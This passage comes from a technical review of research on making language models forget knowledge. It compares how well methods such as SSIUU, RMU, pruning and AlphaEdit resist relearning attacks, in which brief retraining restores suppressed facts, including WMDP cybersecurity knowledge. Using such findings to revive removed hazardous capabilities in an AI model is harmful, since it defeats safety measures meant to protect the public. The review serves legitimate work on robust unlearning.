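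The researchers' own method, SSIUU, penalizes changes to the negative contributions, so the model has to forget by reducing the positive ones. This brought the intermediate predictions close to 50%. To test relearning, they retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and measured accuracy on the rest.

| Method | Llama, forgotten facts after retraining | Llama, retained facts before retraining | Qwen 2.5 3B, forgotten facts after retraining | Qwen 2.5 3B, retained facts before retraining |
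|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 48.1% | 81.0% | 27.8% | 62.1% |
| The same with SSIUU | 14.8% | 84.7% | 4.8% | 75.9% |

Less knowledge returned with SSIUU, and the models also kept more of the other facts. However, each question had three options, so a model that made new random guesses would be right about a third of the time. The test also left out forgotten facts that the unlearned model had answered correctly by chance. The scores of 14.8% and 4.8% are below a third, which could mean that the models had forgotten the facts and kept making the same wrong guesses, or that they still avoided the right answers.

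The same baseline weakens Yang and colleagues' report that training on ordinary instructions also revived forgotten facts, because no method's score in Llama rose above 33%. On questions about invented authors, SSIUU reduced recovery after retraining on some of the forgotten examples, but made no difference after training on ordinary instructions.

Weighting parameter changes by Fisher information doesn't necessarily prevent a method from suppressing knowledge instead of deleting it. *Suppression is not Deletion* tested four methods for making code models forget outdated library functions, including one that weights its changes this way. Linear probes on the models' layers could still distinguish outdated from current usage.

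Old knowledge can also survive in parts of the model that an edit didn't change. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, replaced facts in Llama 3 8B, such as who is president of the United States. The edited model gave the new answer to a plain prompt, but often returned to the old answer if the prompt began with text about the old answer. When that text was a Wikipedia summary, models edited with the AlphaEdit method gave the old answer in 72.5% of test cases. The rate for ordinary facts is probably lower, because the researchers selected cases where the old answer had returned after editing. They traced the old answers partly to attention heads in later layers, whereas AlphaEdit changes MLP weights.

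### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) classify forgetting by whether brief retraining restores performance. They call it reversible if performance returns close to its original level and irreversible if it stays low. Irreversible forgetting counts as targeted removal only if the performance loss is limited to the forget set.

Researchers used 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, an open language model, forget text. The table shows its percent accuracy for two learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights.

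| | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9 | 65.5 |
| **Low learning rate** | | |
| After unlearning | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| After retraining | 80.8 | 65.2 |
| **Learning rate ten times higher** | | |
| After unlearning | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After retraining | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The model recovered both kinds of knowledge with the low rate and permanently lost both with the high rate, so neither result is successful removal. Accuracy after unlearning doesn't distinguish these cases well, because the model seems badly damaged in both.

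Activations were a better guide to whether the knowledge was gone. Xu and colleagues found that the main directions of variation in each layer's activations changed little after unlearning when the forgetting was reversible, and substantially when it was irreversible. They explain that small weight changes near the output can ruin a model's predictions while leaving its features intact. A large change in activations doesn't prove that only the targeted knowledge was removed, though, since it also occurs when the whole model breaks down.

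A later version of *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, published in 2026, concludes that irreversible forgetting without general damage is exceptionally hard to achieve, though it reports one apparent case.

The definition of reversible forgetting is also broad, because it allows retraining on the forgotten text itself, which could teach the text to a model that had never seen it. Recovery is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge if the retraining data don't contain the target, or if a model that never learned the target doesn't learn it from the same retraining.

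### Does overlap explain why knowledge returns?

The target knowledge could return because training on retained knowledge also restores the features the two share. Alternatively, the edit may have changed the weights so little that almost any further training can undo it.

The results for logical clauses give some support to both explanations. Recovery was more common when clauses shared variables, as we would expect if overlap mattered. But it was also common when they didn't, and the weights had moved even less in the networks with shared variables.

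Kodama and colleagues favour the explanation based on shared features because retraining changed the weights in a direction almost exactly parallel to the original edit, which random drift would not do. However, their measure doesn't distinguish movement back towards the original weights from movement further away. The variables in a clause also play the same role, so the edit may have changed all their weights by similar amounts, and retraining may have done the same. The two changes would then be parallel even if retraining didn't reverse the edit.

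In the autoencoders of Samanta and colleagues, overlap between A and B made almost no difference to recovery. Restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.811 when the two features were perpendicular and 0.815 when they were opposite. B still overlapped with other features in both cases, because 16 features shared four dimensions. But this kind of recovery doesn't need overlap, since B's signal was still in the hidden layer and restoring the bias was enough to let it through.

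Experiments on image classifiers suggest that small weight changes matter. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tried to make a classifier forget 500 unusual images of airplanes. Several methods lowered accuracy on these images to around 50%, but training on the retained images alone raised it back to nearly 100%. A classifier that had never been trained on the 500 images stayed at around 50% after the same training, so the knowledge must have survived in the edited classifiers.

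Methods that moved the weights further from their original values generally resisted recovery better. Even adding random noise to every weight and then training on the retained images worked well. But the most resistant classifiers also had the lowest accuracy on new images, which Siddiqui and colleagues describe as a trade-off between resistance and general performance.

Distance was a weaker predictor in language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 unlearned Llama models and found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between distance and the amount of knowledge that returned. The correlation was −0.78 for a score based on which weights had changed. This score is high when the changes fall on weights whose inputs are more active on forget text than on retain text.

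A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so training can't change weights whose inputs are inactive on the retraining text, and an edit to those weights survives. This protection weakens if the retraining text includes forgotten material, because that activates the inputs again. The score still predicted recovery in that case, and the correlations are for that case.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues also built a pruning method that sets such weights to zero. The table shows its results on the WMDP cybersecurity questions with Qwen2.5-14B. The retraining used only retain data.

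| | WMDP cybersecurity | The same after retraining | MMLU before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Pruning | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

RMU did almost no damage to general knowledge, but about 70% of the accuracy it had removed came back. The effect of pruning lasted, but pruning also lowered the MMLU score by 12 points. This general damage may account for some of the pruned model's lower cybersecurity score.

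Overlap may make this trade-off worse. When features share inputs, most inputs that are active on forget text are also active on retain text, and Chen, Hsieh and colleagues note that nearly every weight matters to both sets to some degree. Changing a shared weight can damage retained knowledge, and training that repairs this damage can also restore the target knowledge. On this account, overlap and small weight changes are compatible explanations, because overlap affects which weights the retraining can reach and the size of the edit affects how much it has to undo.

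*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that existing methods mainly alter the dominant directions in a model's activations, and that retraining reverses these changes more easily than changes to minor directions. This fits the lasting effect of CIR, which removes common directions from its updates. CIR, the oracle in LACUNA and, to a lesser extent, PISCES all combined low collateral damage with some resistance to relearning, so a lack of side effects doesn't always mean that the knowledge is only hidden.
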